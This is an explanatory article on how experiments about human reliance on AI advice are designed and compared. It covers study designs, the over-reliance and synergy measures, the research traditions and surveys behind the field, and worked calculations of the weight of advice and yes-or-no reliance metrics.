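# How experiments on human reliance on AI advice are designed, measured and compared

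## The parts of an experiment on AI advice

Experiments on AI advice examine how people make decisions when a computer system recommends an answer that they can follow or ignore. Hospitals, banks, courts and employers have all introduced such systems. Full automation raises safety, ethical and legal objections, while unaided human judgment can be slow and inaccurate, so these organizations often have a person work with the system and make the final decision. Whether the system's advice helps depends on when that person follows it. Researchers in several fields study this by giving people decisions to make with and without the advice. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed this work and found tasks ranging from diagnosing disease to guessing how many jellybeans are in a picture.

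### One trial

The basic unit is the trial, in which one participant deals with one case, such as a loan application. The participant reads the applicant's income, existing debts and the sum requested, along with the AI advice, which might be the word "refuse" or an estimated 70% chance of repayment. The participant then approves or refuses the loan. Researchers score this final decision against a ground truth, the outcome or label that counts as correct. In this example, the ground truth is whether the borrower repaid the loan, which the researchers already know because they take the application from old records. After a series of such cases, they can calculate how often the participant was right.

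Studies differ in when they show participants the advice. In a two-stage (or sequential) design, the participant decides, sees the advice, and then decides again. In a one-stage (or concurrent) design, the participant sees the case and the advice together and decides once.

Establishing the ground truth can be harder than it seems. Whether a loan was repaid is a matter of fact, but whether an online comment is toxic depends on who reads it. Lai and colleagues caution that accuracy might be a poor measure of performance in tasks like the second. Even lending records lack outcomes for the applicants who were turned away, because a lender learns whether someone repays only after granting the loan.

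An experiment can use an actual AI or a simulated one. In many experiments, the researchers write or choose the advice themselves and present it as the output of an AI, a method called simulated AI or "Wizard of Oz". This lets them control how often the advice is wrong, and in what way, but the errors they invent may not resemble those of a working model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 15 used an actual AI and 7 used a simulated one.

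Participants usually don't suffer when a loan goes bad. Some researchers pay a small bonus for correct answers, which gives people a reason to try but hardly puts them in the position of a bank employee, let alone a judge or a surgeon. Lai and colleagues warn that findings about reliance from low-risk settings may not hold in high-risk ones.

### What researchers vary and what they measure

To learn what causes people to follow advice, researchers change a feature of the trial and compare the decisions. They may change the accuracy of the advice, add an explanation, or show how uncertain the system is. Each version of the trial is called a condition. In a between-subjects experiment, each participant sees only one condition, and the researchers compare groups of people. In a within-subjects experiment, each participant goes through all the conditions.

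Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, used a between-subjects design with human advisors instead of an AI. They asked 67 undergraduates to estimate the calories in 20 foods and paid a bonus for every estimate within 15% of the true value. In the "full-view" condition, 34 students gave an estimate, saw five other people's estimates, and then gave a final one. In the "blindfolded" condition, the other 33 students saw a code letter instead of the food's name, along with six other people's estimates. The full-view students' estimates were off by an average of 91.2 calories before they saw the advice and 76.2 after. The blindfolded students' estimates were off by an average of 66.0 calories.

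That result had two possible causes, since the full-view students knew the food and had also committed to a first estimate. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel ran a second experiment, with 89 students, in which nobody gave a first estimate. The gap stayed almost the same (76.0 against 66.1), so knowing the name of the food was enough to produce it. Many experiments on AI advice also compare conditions that differ in two ways, and a follow-up like this is often the only way to tell which difference mattered.

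Bonaccio's *Determining the relative importance of antecedents to advice utilization* used a within-subjects design, in which each participant dealt with advisors who differed in expertise, confidence and intentions. Each participant serves as their own comparison, so differences in skill between people do not obscure the effect of the conditions. The drawback is carry-over, since a participant who has just caught the AI in a gross error may also distrust its next recommendation, whatever condition it belongs to.

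Researchers can record how often people are right, how often they agree with the advice, and how often they change their minds after seeing it. They can also ask people how confident they are, how far they trust the system, or whether they find it fair. These answers do not always match behaviour. In the first calorie experiment, the blindfolded students made better estimates than the full-view students but were less confident in them, averaging 47% against 56%.

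### Three scores and the terms built on them

Most studies compare some or all of the following: the performance of the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI. In an invented example, a participant working alone judges 65 of 100 loan applications correctly, and the AI judges 80 correctly. With the AI's advice, the participant follows it in 70 of the 80 cases where it is right and in 15 of the 20 where it is wrong. The participant now judges 75 applications correctly, by accepting 70 correct recommendations and overruling 5 wrong ones.

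| Term | Meaning | Example from the lending study |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Behaviour: the extent to which a person's final decisions follow the AI advice | The participant decides as the AI recommends on 85 of 100 applications |
| Trust | Attitude: the belief that the AI will help in an uncertain situation | The participant ticks "agree" beside "I can depend on this system" |
| Over-reliance | Following AI advice that is wrong | The AI recommends approval, the participant approves, and the borrower defaults |
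| Under-reliance | Rejecting AI advice that is right | The AI recommends approval of a sound applicant and the participant refuses |
| Appropriate reliance | Following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong | The participant approves the sound applicant and overrules the AI on the bad risk |
| Augmentation | The person with AI does better than the person alone | 75 correct decisions with the AI, 65 without |
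| Synergy, or complementary performance | The person with AI does better than the better of person alone and AI alone | 86 correct decisions, where the AI alone manages 80 and the person alone 65 |

The participant in the example achieved augmentation without synergy. Someone who accepts every recommendation scores 80, the same as the AI. Rejecting a good recommendation loses a point, and rejecting a bad one gains a point. This participant rejected 10 good ones and 5 bad ones, and so finished five points below the AI. To reach 86, the participant could have rejected 8 bad ones and only 2 good ones. When the AI is the stronger party, synergy therefore requires people to reject more bad recommendations than good ones, and rejecting a higher percentage of the bad ones is not enough. This standard is hard to meet with an accurate AI, because few of its recommendations are wrong, and meta-analyses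 find that experiments seldom meet it.

In the calorie experiment, students also gained from the advice but did worse than if they had simply averaged it. Advice reduced the full-view students' average error from 91.2 to 76.2. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel calculated that a plain average of five opinions, the number of advisory estimates those students saw, would have been off by 58.8.

Reliance is harder to measure from such data than performance. The participant in the lending example agreed with the AI 85 times, but would have made many of those decisions without it. As Raees and Papangelis stress, a rate of agreement does not show how the advice influenced the decision. Two-stage experiments use formulas that try to separate influence from coincidental agreement. There is also no settled formal definition of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis distinguish three views of it in their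 22 experiments, and decision theorists have proposed a second definition of over-reliance and under-reliance.

Trust has to be measured separately from reliance, because people can trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe a sequence from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and other factors can affect whether one leads to the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on or find that doing so isn't worth the effort. People can also rely on a system they don't trust, as when an employee has little faith in a system but has to use it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people will do with the advice.

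### Three research traditions

Psychologists studied advice long before experiments used AI advisors. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced the judge-advisor system, in which a "judge" makes the decision and at least one "advisor" offers an opinion. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) explains that earlier research on groups mostly dealt with equal partners and research on individual decisions left out other people, so neither covered the ordinary situation in which someone takes advice and remains responsible for the outcome.

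The usual judge-advisor procedure is the two-stage design, and researchers often prefer numerical tasks, such as the calorie estimates, because these show how far a person moves toward the advice. The most robust finding is that people move too little. Treffenstädt reports that they discount advice in favour of their own opinion even when they receive feedback on their performance, and even when the advice is a statistical forecast better than their own. Many of these experiments had no advisor present and only showed participants numbers that a computer had generated or earlier participants had left behind. Researchers could therefore easily adapt the procedure by telling participants that the numbers came from an AI. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential procedure. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies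 on Advice-Based Decisions*, examined 143 studies from 2006 to 2020 and found, alongside laboratory experiments, a separate stream of work that observes advice in organisations.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people operate machines, have tried to explain accidents involving automation. Lee and See describe the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation failed and then ran aground. They also mention paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named both kinds of failure. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly. Disuse is the neglect of automation, and false alarms are a common cause. They added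 a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on the people who must work with it. The ideas of over-reliance and under-reliance come from misuse and disuse, but most advice experiments have no equivalent term for abuse. They take the system as given and examine only the user.

The typical human-factors task measures how well people notice that automation has failed. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes an experiment in which 40 undergraduates watched an automated system for failures while managing fuel and tracking a target by hand, in two 40-minute sessions. Results have been inconsistent. In this experiment, students who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency were worse at monitoring. But Lee and See cite a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability was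 constant, high-complacency participants caught 53.4% of the failures and low-complacency participants caught 18.7%.

User tests of AI explanations came from computer science. Researchers had built tools that show, for example, which words in a text led a model to its prediction, and they wanted to know whether people could use them. Some invented tasks for these tests. Lai and colleagues describe experiments by Lage, Narayanan and their co-workers in which participants predicted the food preferences of aliens or chose medicines for fictional symptoms. Participants have no prior knowledge of such subjects, so expertise cannot distort the comparison between explanations. For the same reason, it is hard to say what a score for the person alone would mean, or what the result implies for an experienced loan officer. Researchers who test explanations have also measured outcomes that researchers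 in the other traditions had less reason to study, such as whether users understood the model or thought it fair.

These origins affect what an experiment can measure as reliance. In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant who makes no effort leaves the first estimate unchanged, and the researchers record that the advice had no influence. The full-view students in the first calorie experiment left their estimates unchanged in 52.5% of cases. In a monitoring task, an operator who makes no effort leaves the automation running, and the researchers record misuse. The same inattention would therefore count as too little reliance in the first experiment and too much in the second. Inattention is unlikely to be the only cause of discounting, since psychologists have other explanations, among them that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not those for the advisor's. But because the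 two kinds of experiment score inattention in opposite ways, the psychologists' finding that people neglect advice and the human-factors finding that people defer to automation contradict each other less directly than they appear to. The measures can't settle the matter either, because there is no way to convert between the distance a person moves toward an estimate, the percentage of failures an operator catches, and a user's rating of an explanation.

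## Surveys of published studies: tasks, participants and kinds of AI help

Experiments from these traditions are hard to compare unless someone describes them in the same terms. Several groups of researchers have tried to do this by collecting published studies and recording what participants had to decide, who they were, what the AI showed them and what the researchers measured. These surveys show which kinds of experiment researchers have run, and so the kind of evidence behind a typical finding about AI advice, but they cannot show whether the advice helps.

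### How the surveys selected studies

Lai and colleagues searched the 2018 to 2021 proceedings of seven computing conferences, added papers they already knew, and followed up references. They included papers that tested people on a decision task, which ruled out games, creative work and the debugging of models. One author noted each paper's tasks, AI and measures, and the group then merged similar labels until everyone agreed. The abstract of their 2021 version mentions over 100 papers, but according to the methods section the search produced over 130, of which over 80 were in scope. They coded only the papers in scope, so "over 80" is the safer figure. The 2023 conference version has a new subtitle, "An Overview of Design Space in Empirical Human-Subject Studies". The design space is the range of choices open to a researcher planning such a study, and Lai and colleagues divide it into three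 parts: the decision task, the AI and the assistance it gives, and the measures.

Later surveys covered narrower topics. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, studied task complexity. They searched one computing library for studies from January 2019 to August 2022 and kept 127 of 5,037 results. Gomez, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, studied the order of interactions between person and AI in 105 articles from 2013 to mid-2023. Raees and Papangelis did the narrowest survey, keeping only the 22 studies from 729 search results that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions.

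A survey's results depend on its rules for finding and including studies. Lai and colleagues included studies that only asked people how well they understood an AI or how fair they found it, while Gomez and colleagues required studies to involve a complete decision. Gomez and colleagues also searched a medical database, which they acknowledge contributed to the large share of healthcare tasks in their review (26 of 108). Percentages from different surveys therefore can't be compared directly.

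### Four ways in which tasks differ

Lai and colleagues first sorted tasks by subject, such as law, medicine, finance and leisure, but found subject a poor guide to whether results from one task apply to another. Medicine, for example, includes both diagnosing cancer and labelling clinical notes. Tasks with the same name can also differ. In experiments where participants predict recidivism (whether a defendant will offend again), some researchers ask for a yes or no about rearrest within two years, others for a likelihood between 0% and 100%, and others for a choice among four outcomes of release on bail. Lai and colleagues therefore proposed four dimensions that apply to tasks in any subject: risk, required expertise, subjectivity, and whether the AI emulates human judgment or discovers patterns that people miss.

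Risk is the harm that a wrong decision could do. A judge who accepts a bad prediction may jail a harmless person, which is a much greater harm than wasting an evening on a bad film recommendation. People may check advice more carefully when a mistake would do more harm. Jacovi and co-workers, cited by Lai and colleagues, argue that researchers can study trust only when the person has something to lose.

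The surveys differ on how much risk the existing tasks involve. Lai and colleagues concluded that most studies deal with high-stakes fields. Salimzadeh and colleagues found that 67.7% of studies did not state the level of risk. After they classified those tasks themselves, 54.8% of all tasks were low-stakes, 39.7% were high-stakes, and the rest had both versions. Part of the disagreement comes from how the tasks were sorted. Lai and colleagues treat finance, which includes predicting house prices, as mostly high-stakes, but Salimzadeh and colleagues list predicting house prices as low-stakes. Salimzadeh and colleagues also classify predicting the nutrition in a meal inconsistently, listing it as high-stakes but elsewhere describing it as low-risk.

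A few researchers have tried to vary participants' own stakes within the experiment. Salimzadeh and colleagues describe an experiment by Guttman and co-workers in which participants checked requests to run software on company computers. In the high-stakes version, a hacker was targeting them, and in the low-stakes version, they could earn an invitation to a party. Other researchers deduct more money for a wrong answer than they pay for a right one.

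Tasks differ in how much expertise they require. Most adults can sort emails by topic, but classifying images of possible cancers requires expertise. A pathologist has some chance of recognising a wrong recommendation about such an image, but a layperson has almost nothing to compare it with and can only follow it or reject it on a general feeling about AI. Both may follow the same wrong advice for different reasons, so a remedy that works for one may fail for the other. Knowledge of AI also matters. Lai and colleagues give the example of a tool that helps pathologists find similar images, where performance depends on both medical training and familiarity with machine learning.

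Subjective tasks such as choosing a song have no answer that is correct for everyone, unlike objective tasks such as predicting whether a borrower will repay. A listener who ignores a recommendation hasn't made an error, so over-reliance and under-reliance can't be defined in the usual way. Researchers can ask an objective question instead, such as which film will earn most at the box office, but they then measure skill at forecasting sales, which may have little to do with how people use recommendations for themselves. Most of the studies that Lai and colleagues reviewed used objective tasks.

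The last dimension is the source of the ground truth. In an emulation task, people supply the correct answers, such as whether a photograph contains a person, and engineers build the AI to reproduce them. In a discovery task, the answers come from events outside human judgment, and the AI may find patterns that people miss. One example is detecting fake hotel reviews, which unaided people do little better than chance. Tasks that require expertise can be of either type. For a doctor, deciding whether a heart rate is abnormal is emulation, because it applies an existing standard, while choosing the best treatment for a cancer is discovery.

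This distinction probably affects reliance more than the others. Anyone can check advice about a photograph by looking at the photograph, so a participant who accepts a wrong answer probably didn't look. Lai and colleagues suggest that gains from AI on such tasks may come from correcting the careless mistakes of online workers. Reading a suspected fake review more closely doesn't help much. If the AI gives an odd reason for flagging the review, the participant can't easily tell whether the reason reflects a real pattern or an accident of the training data. An intervention that makes people pay attention could therefore reduce over-reliance on AI in photograph tasks but not in review tasks. Most existing studies use discovery tasks, but Lai and colleagues found that researchers often don't explain their choice of task type.

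### Task complexity

Two tasks can match on all four dimensions and still differ in how much a person has to take in. Salimzadeh and colleagues measured this with a framework that Robert Wood developed in the 1980s, which defines three kinds of complexity:

- Component complexity is the number of distinct pieces of information a person needs to process.
- Coordinative complexity is the number of steps the person takes.
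- Dynamic complexity is the amount by which the information or the steps change during the task.

Salimzadeh and colleagues illustrate component, coordinative and dynamic complexity with a two-stage recidivism task. The participant sees seven facts about a defendant (race, gender, age, number of prior offences, name of the charge, degree of the charge and days in custody) and then the AI's prediction, so the component complexity is 8. The participant decides, reviews the prediction and decides again, so the coordinative complexity is 3. Nothing changes during the task, so the dynamic complexity is 0. In Wood's theory, overall complexity is a weighted sum, α × component + β × coordinative + γ × dynamic. Nobody knows what the weights should be, so the researchers kept the three scores separate.

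A complex task can give people too much information. They may then need the AI more, and following it could be sensible, but the overload also makes the AI's errors harder to notice, which leads to over-reliance. Salimzadeh and colleagues found only three studies in which researchers considered complexity when designing the tasks. Bansal and co-workers found that people and AI together did worse as the number of visible features rose. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-workers found that participants had trouble detecting the AI's errors when they saw more features. Tolmeijer and co-workers compared two levels of complexity and found no difference in performance, because participants learned as they went along. This is too little evidence to predict the effect of a given increase in complexity.

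The average component complexity across all the studies was 6.9, excluding the 12% of tasks that scored between 24 and 132. Simple tasks were almost always low-stakes and open to anyone, and the most complex ones were usually closer to real decisions. Complexity also varied widely within a single kind of task. Five recidivism experiments that Salimzadeh and colleagues list have component scores of 8, 10, 11, 11 and 132. The experiment that scored 132 also asked about loans and used scatter plots to show relationships among its 18 variables. A reader who compares two recidivism studies may therefore be comparing tasks of very different complexity.

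The scores need some caution. Salimzadeh and colleagues count every case as at least one step, so a study of drinking-glass quality with 210 questions has a coordinative score of 420, which reflects the length of the session more than the difficulty of any one decision. Their rules for combinations of features also produce very large numbers. If a display shows *n* features and the correlations among all their combinations, they count 2ⁿ − 1 pieces of information. This gives a reasonable three for two features but 127 for seven, and few participants would consider 127 separate things. In one of their worked examples, counting combinations this way raises the dynamic score from 0 to 120 when an explanation lets people change the features. The framework also leaves out stakes and does not distinguish a simple table from a difficult graph. Its most useful point may be that explanations, which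 researchers add to make a decision easier, also give the participant more information to read and process.

### What the AI shows the participant

Lai and colleagues divide assistance into four groups. The simplest is a prediction, which can be a yes or no, a category or a number. Most systems show only their top answer, although some offer alternatives. Some researchers show no prediction, either because they are studying how people perceive the system or want to leave as much of the decision as possible to the person.

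Information about an individual prediction helps the person judge whether to follow it. The most common form of uncertainty information is a confidence score, such as a 70% probability that the borrower will repay. In principle, people can take a low score as a reason to rely on their own judgment. This only works if the scores are accurate, and some deep learning models (neural networks with many layers) tend to give scores that are too high. Lai and colleagues found little discussion of whether the scores in these experiments were reliable or whether participants understood them.

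This group also includes several kinds of explanation for single predictions. In the lending example, the AI could list the features that most affected its prediction, such as income and existing debts. It could show similar past applicants and whether they repaid. It could also give a counterfactual explanation of what would have changed the result, for instance that the applicant would have received the loan if their income had been $10,000 higher. Other systems give a rule or a written reason.

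Some models are simple enough to provide such explanations directly. In a linear model, for example, the weight on each feature shows how much it contributes. For more complicated models, researchers apply a separate method after training, such as LIME or SHAP. LIME changes parts of the input and fits a linear model that approximates the original model near that one case. SHAP calculates how much each feature changes the prediction, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. Both methods give approximations, and critics question how faithfully they represent the model. If participants reject good advice after a poor explanation, their decision may reflect the explanation method more than their willingness to rely on AI.

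Another group is information about the model as a whole, including its accuracy, its training data and the features that matter most overall. Researchers can find those features by scrambling one feature at a time and measuring how much the model's errors increase. Participants can use an accuracy figure to judge how often to expect mistakes, but not which cases the model will get wrong. The figure usually comes from test data, so participants may experience a different accuracy in use. Yin and co-workers have studied what happens when the stated and experienced accuracy differ.

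The remaining group covers workflow and user control. Participants may have to decide before they see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or go through training, and they may receive feedback on outcomes. They may also be able to override the system, correct it, or ask for advice only when they want it. These features change what the person does, even when the prediction stays the same. Few studies examined them, but those that did found that they affected how people used the model's information.

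More information does not reliably improve reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found that interventions had a positive effect on appropriate reliance in 7, a negative effect in 5 and no explicit effect in 6. The results are hard to interpret partly because researchers usually test only one element or a few. An explanation might help when the AI also shows its confidence and do harm when it doesn't, but an experiment on the explanation alone could not detect this. Lai and colleagues add that researchers often study an explanation method because it has become available, and choose a task for it afterwards.

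Lai and colleagues separate measures of the decision, such as accuracy, speed and mental effort, from measures of people's response to the AI. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so some researchers report false positives and false negatives separately when one kind of error is worse. When participants estimate a probability, researchers may use a version of the Brier score, which is 1 − (prediction − outcome)². A participant who gives a borrower a 70% chance of repaying scores 0.91 if the borrower repays and 0.51 if not. Two studies with the same participants could reach different conclusions because they use different measures. If the borrower repays, a participant who moves from 55% to 70% after advice improves on the Brier measure but has not changed a yes-or-no decision.

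### Simulated AI

Lai and colleagues list 11 papers that used simulated AI, in which the researchers supply the advice themselves. Gomez and colleagues count 39 among their 105 articles, and Raees and Papangelis count 7 among 22. The surveys may differ because of their selection rules, but the method is still common in the newest one.

Researchers who simulate an AI can control its errors and change an explanation without changing the prediction. With a working model, accuracy, errors and explanations tend to vary together. A more accurate model may also make different kinds of mistakes, so researchers who compare it with a weaker one can't be sure that accuracy caused the difference in reliance. Simulation also saves the work of building a system.

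The main drawback of simulating the AI is that its errors may be unrealistic, which can bias the result in either direction. Suppose that a real lending model is wrong mostly about self-employed applicants. A participant could notice this after a few cases and start to check those applications carefully. If the researchers spread the same number of errors at random, participants have no pattern to notice, and they will seem worse at appropriate reliance than they would be with the real model. If the researchers invent errors that are easy to spot, participants will seem better at it. Simulated explanations have a similar problem, because one written by hand may be clearer than any that existing methods would produce. Lai and colleagues advise researchers to show that the simulation is close enough to the model behaviour they are interested in, and to state where it isn't.

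Experiments that use an actual model can still be unrealistic. More of the papers that Lai and colleagues reviewed used simple models, such as logistic regression and decision trees, than deep learning. Simple models are easier to build and explain, and they can be about as accurate on data with few features. But researchers can display almost all of a simple model's reasoning to participants, which they can't do with a large neural network.

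### Tasks, participants and sessions that differ from working life

The surveys agree on several weaknesses in how researchers choose tasks and participants. Many researchers choose a task because a dataset exists. Recidivism is a common subject because there are public records on defendants, especially the COMPAS dataset, while hiring has received relatively little attention despite public concern about AI in recruitment. Another popular dataset asks whether a person earns over $50,000 a year, a threshold that inflation has made outdated and that Lai and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. Salimzadeh and colleagues found little depth in the reasons researchers gave for their choice of task. One study used a task because its field had plenty of datasets, and another because earlier studies had used it. Repeating a task makes studies easier to compare, but studies of recidivism can't show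 whether their findings apply to employers.

Most of these experiments use people who don't do the job being studied. Gomez and colleagues found that experiments on 60 of 108 tasks used non-experts. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and only 2 used people with knowledge of the field or of AI. Most of those 22 appeared between 2023 and 2025, well after Lai and colleagues criticised the practice. Researchers use novices mainly because experts are expensive and hard to recruit, which tends to keep studies of experts small, while websites that pay people for short tasks can supply hundreds of laypeople. Salimzadeh and colleagues point out that researchers then simplify the task, or invent one, to suit what these workers know.

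Using lay participants can distort measurements of both augmentation and synergy. Lay people score poorly alone on a medical task, so almost any competent AI will improve their results, and augmentation will look easy to achieve. They are also unlikely to catch the AI's mistakes, so synergy will look harder to achieve than it might be for doctors. Because these biases run in opposite directions, a reader can't simply adjust the result up or down to estimate how professionals would do. Results from novices are more informative when the real users are also novices, as with a tool that recommends films or helps people search for a house.

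Laboratory sessions also differ from working life. In a typical experiment, participants judge a series of unrelated cases and then leave. Lai and colleagues note that this design leaves out how people learn to use a system, the workload and time pressure they face when deciding, and their experience with the system over months. Gomez and colleagues add that most experiments end before participants face the consequences of their decisions.

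Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, argue that a long series of decisions could make participants complacent and so cause over-reliance, and that many real decisions do not come in such series. Salimzadeh and colleagues found an average of 25.1 steps per study. Some studies had far more, often because researchers wanted to see how people behave over time. Salimzadeh and colleagues warn of mental fatigue and recommend several shorter sessions instead. A long series can be realistic for some tasks, such as a radiologist reading images, but for decisions people rarely make, such as buying a house, later trials may mainly measure fatigue.

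### The order of events, and the setting around them

Lai and colleagues describe what the AI provides, but say less about who acts and when. In an earlier version of their review, *Designing AI Support for Human Involvement in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2024), Gomez and colleagues noted that the existing overview of assistance had only a few examples of user control. They broke each experiment into single actions, such as "predict", "display", "request" and "modify", recorded who performed them and in what order, and grouped the resulting sequences into seven patterns. A sequence can contain more than one pattern. The 105 articles contained 131 sequences because some researchers tested several versions.

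| Pattern | What happens | Sequences with this pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | The person sees the case and the AI's answer together | 67 | Predicting whether a student will pass or fail |
| AI-follow | The person answers first, then sees the AI's answer | 28 | Predicting the outcome of a speed date |
| Request-driven | The person has to ask for advice or an explanation | 25 | Asking an AI to suggest a house |
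| Secondary assistance | The AI provides related information that does not answer the question | 16 | Seeing a risk score before making an investment |
| User-guided adjustment | The person changes the inputs or corrects the AI | 9 | Altering a defendant's details to see how the prediction changes |
| Delegation | The person or the AI hands the decision to the other | 9 | Letting an AI invest part of one's money |
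| AI-guided dialogue | The AI asks for information step by step, then answers | 6 | Describing a bird's features to identify it |

AI-first corresponds to the one-stage design and AI-follow to the two-stage design. AI-first was more than twice as common in this survey, whereas nearly all the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a two-stage design. The two findings are compatible because Raees and Papangelis selected studies that measured appropriate reliance, and a first answer helps researchers tell whether advice changed someone's mind. Much of the detailed evidence on appropriate reliance therefore comes from a procedure that is less common in the wider literature.

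Gomez and colleagues found 14 AI-first sequences and 4 AI-follow in healthcare, but 7 AI-first and 8 AI-follow in artificial tasks, such as those researchers invent for the laboratory. If people rely on AI differently in healthcare experiments and in artificial ones, the cause could be the subject, the participants or the order in which they saw the advice. Averaging results by subject would mix these causes together. Readers can see this problem from the patterns, but could not see it from a list of assistance types.

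The table also shows that in most of these experiments, the AI gave its answer and the person accepted or rejected it. Only six sequences involved a guided dialogue, and the search ended in June 2023, so the review contains little about the chatbots that people now consult. The patterns are based on what the interface permitted, and a person who could request an explanation may never have done so.

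Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, cover much more than the events on the screen. They propose six elements: the social and technical context, the theory of decision-making behind the design, the people involved, the AI's capabilities, the interaction, and the evaluation. They drew on a series of workshops and their reading of recent research, so unlike the other surveys, theirs has no sample of studies and no counts. They cite the patterns of Gomez and colleagues as one part of the interaction element, and their lists of AI capabilities and user characteristics overlap with what Lai and colleagues had already described.

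The largest addition is context, which includes who has authority over the decision, how many people take part, how quickly they have to act, and whether they agree on the goal. For example, a loan officer whose manager reviews every case in which she overrules the AI may follow advice she believes is wrong, because she would have to explain rejecting it. An experiment in which each participant decides alone, without a manager, would miss this effect even if it used real loan officers and a real model.

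Turchi and colleagues also ask researchers to state their theory of decision-making. Researchers with a normative view think people should make the best possible choice given the information, so they count a departure from an optimal recommendation as an error. Those with a descriptive view study how people actually decide and assume that the shortcuts people take often work well. Those with a prescriptive view accept that people have limits and look for support that would help them decide better. If a nurse ignored a correct recommendation, a normative researcher would record an error, while a descriptive researcher would ask what she had noticed about the patient.

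Their evaluation element adds outcomes that accuracy scores leave out, such as whether people keep their skills, whether they still have a real say in the decision, and whether anyone can later trace who contributed what. Turchi and colleagues believe that neglect of the six elements helps explain why synergy is rare. This is plausible, but they report no experiment in which attention to all six produced synergy, and such a broad list would be hard to test as a whole. Researchers can't randomly assign participants to a different manager or a year of using the system as easily as they can assign them to see an explanation or not, so most of what Turchi and colleagues add to the earlier surveys will have to be studied in actual workplaces.

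## Two-stage experiments: a decision before and after the advice

To find out whether AI advice changed a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. In a two-stage experiment, they ask the person for an answer, often with a confidence rating, before showing the advice, and for a final answer afterward. They score the final answer as the decision and use the first as the baseline.

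Nearly all the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this procedure, mainly because most formulas for appropriate reliance need an answer given before the advice. This first answer also provides a baseline for each participant on every case, so researchers don't have to estimate one from a separate group. If researchers simulate the AI, they can also choose advice that contradicts the first answer. But participants commit to an answer before they see the advice, which may change how they use it.

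### Numerical answers and the weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance to the advice that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a student estimates that a snack has 40 calories, sees advice of 60, and settles on 50. The student has moved 10 of a possible 20 calories, so the weight is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. Because the units cancel, researchers can put estimates of calories, house prices and distances on the same scale. The formula in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis has the numerator and denominator swapped, so it would give this student a weight of 2.

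The formula fails when the advice equals the first answer, because the denominator is then zero. Researchers have to leave out these trials, although advice that confirms an answer may still have an effect, for instance on confidence. Advice that is very close to the first answer can produce extreme weights. A student who starts at 59 calories, sees 60 and ends at 62 gets a weight of 3 for a change of three calories. Someone who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight, such as −0.25 for starting at 40, seeing 60 and ending at 35. Researchers often cut such values off at 0 and 1, which can change the average.

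An average weight may also match no participant's behavior. If half the participants ignore the advice and half adopt it, the mean is 0.5, the same as if everyone had moved halfway. A designer would want to distinguish these cases, because people who ignore advice need a reason to consider it and people who adopt it fully need a reason to check it. In the first calorie experiment, the full-view students left about half their estimates unchanged, so a mean weight would have combined many zeros with the nonzero weights from the estimates that did move.

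Finally, the weight measures how far people moved toward the advice, but not whether they should have. If the snack has 40 calories, the student who moved from 40 to 50 made a correct estimate wrong. The best weight depends on how accurate the student and the advisor are, and calculating it requires a rational benchmark from decision theory.

### One hundred yes-or-no decisions

When the answer is yes or no, participants can't move partway toward the advice, so researchers count cases instead. There are many ways to count them, and an invented example shows how much the choice matters. For each of 100 hotel reviews, a participant judges whether it is fake, sees the AI's judgment, and then decides again. The results before the advice are as follows.

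| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right at first | 50 | 10 |
| Person wrong at first | 30 | 10 |

The participant starts with 60 correct answers and the AI has 80. Each review has only two possible answers, so when both are wrong, they have given the same answer. They therefore agree at first on 60 reviews (50 where both are right and 10 where both are wrong) and disagree on 40. The participant keeps every answer that the AI agrees with. The participant switches to the AI's answer on 21 of the 30 reviews that only the AI judged correctly, and gives up a correct answer on 4 of the 10 that only the participant judged correctly.

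| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | (50 + 21 + 6) / 100 | 77% |
| Agreement with the AI | (60 + 21 + 4) / 100 | 85% |
| Switching, as a share of disagreements | (21 + 4) / 40 | 62.5% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | (21 + 6) / 40 | 67.5% |
| Relative AI reliance: switching when only the AI was right | 21 / 30 | 70% |
| Relative self-reliance: not switching when only the person was right | 6 / 10 | 60% |
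| Under-reliance: rejecting right advice | 9 / 80 | 11.25% |
| Over-reliance: ending with the AI's wrong answer | (10 + 4) / 20 | 70% |
| Over-reliance, leaving out cases where both were wrong at first | 4 / 10 | 40% |

The participant gained 17 correct answers from the advice but finished three short of the AI, which is augmentation without synergy. Of the 85 final answers that agreed with the AI, 60 already agreed before the participant saw the advice. The switching rate excludes those 60 and is the closest equivalent to the weight of advice. On each disagreement, the participant moves either all the way toward the AI's answer or not at all, and the average movement is 62.5%.

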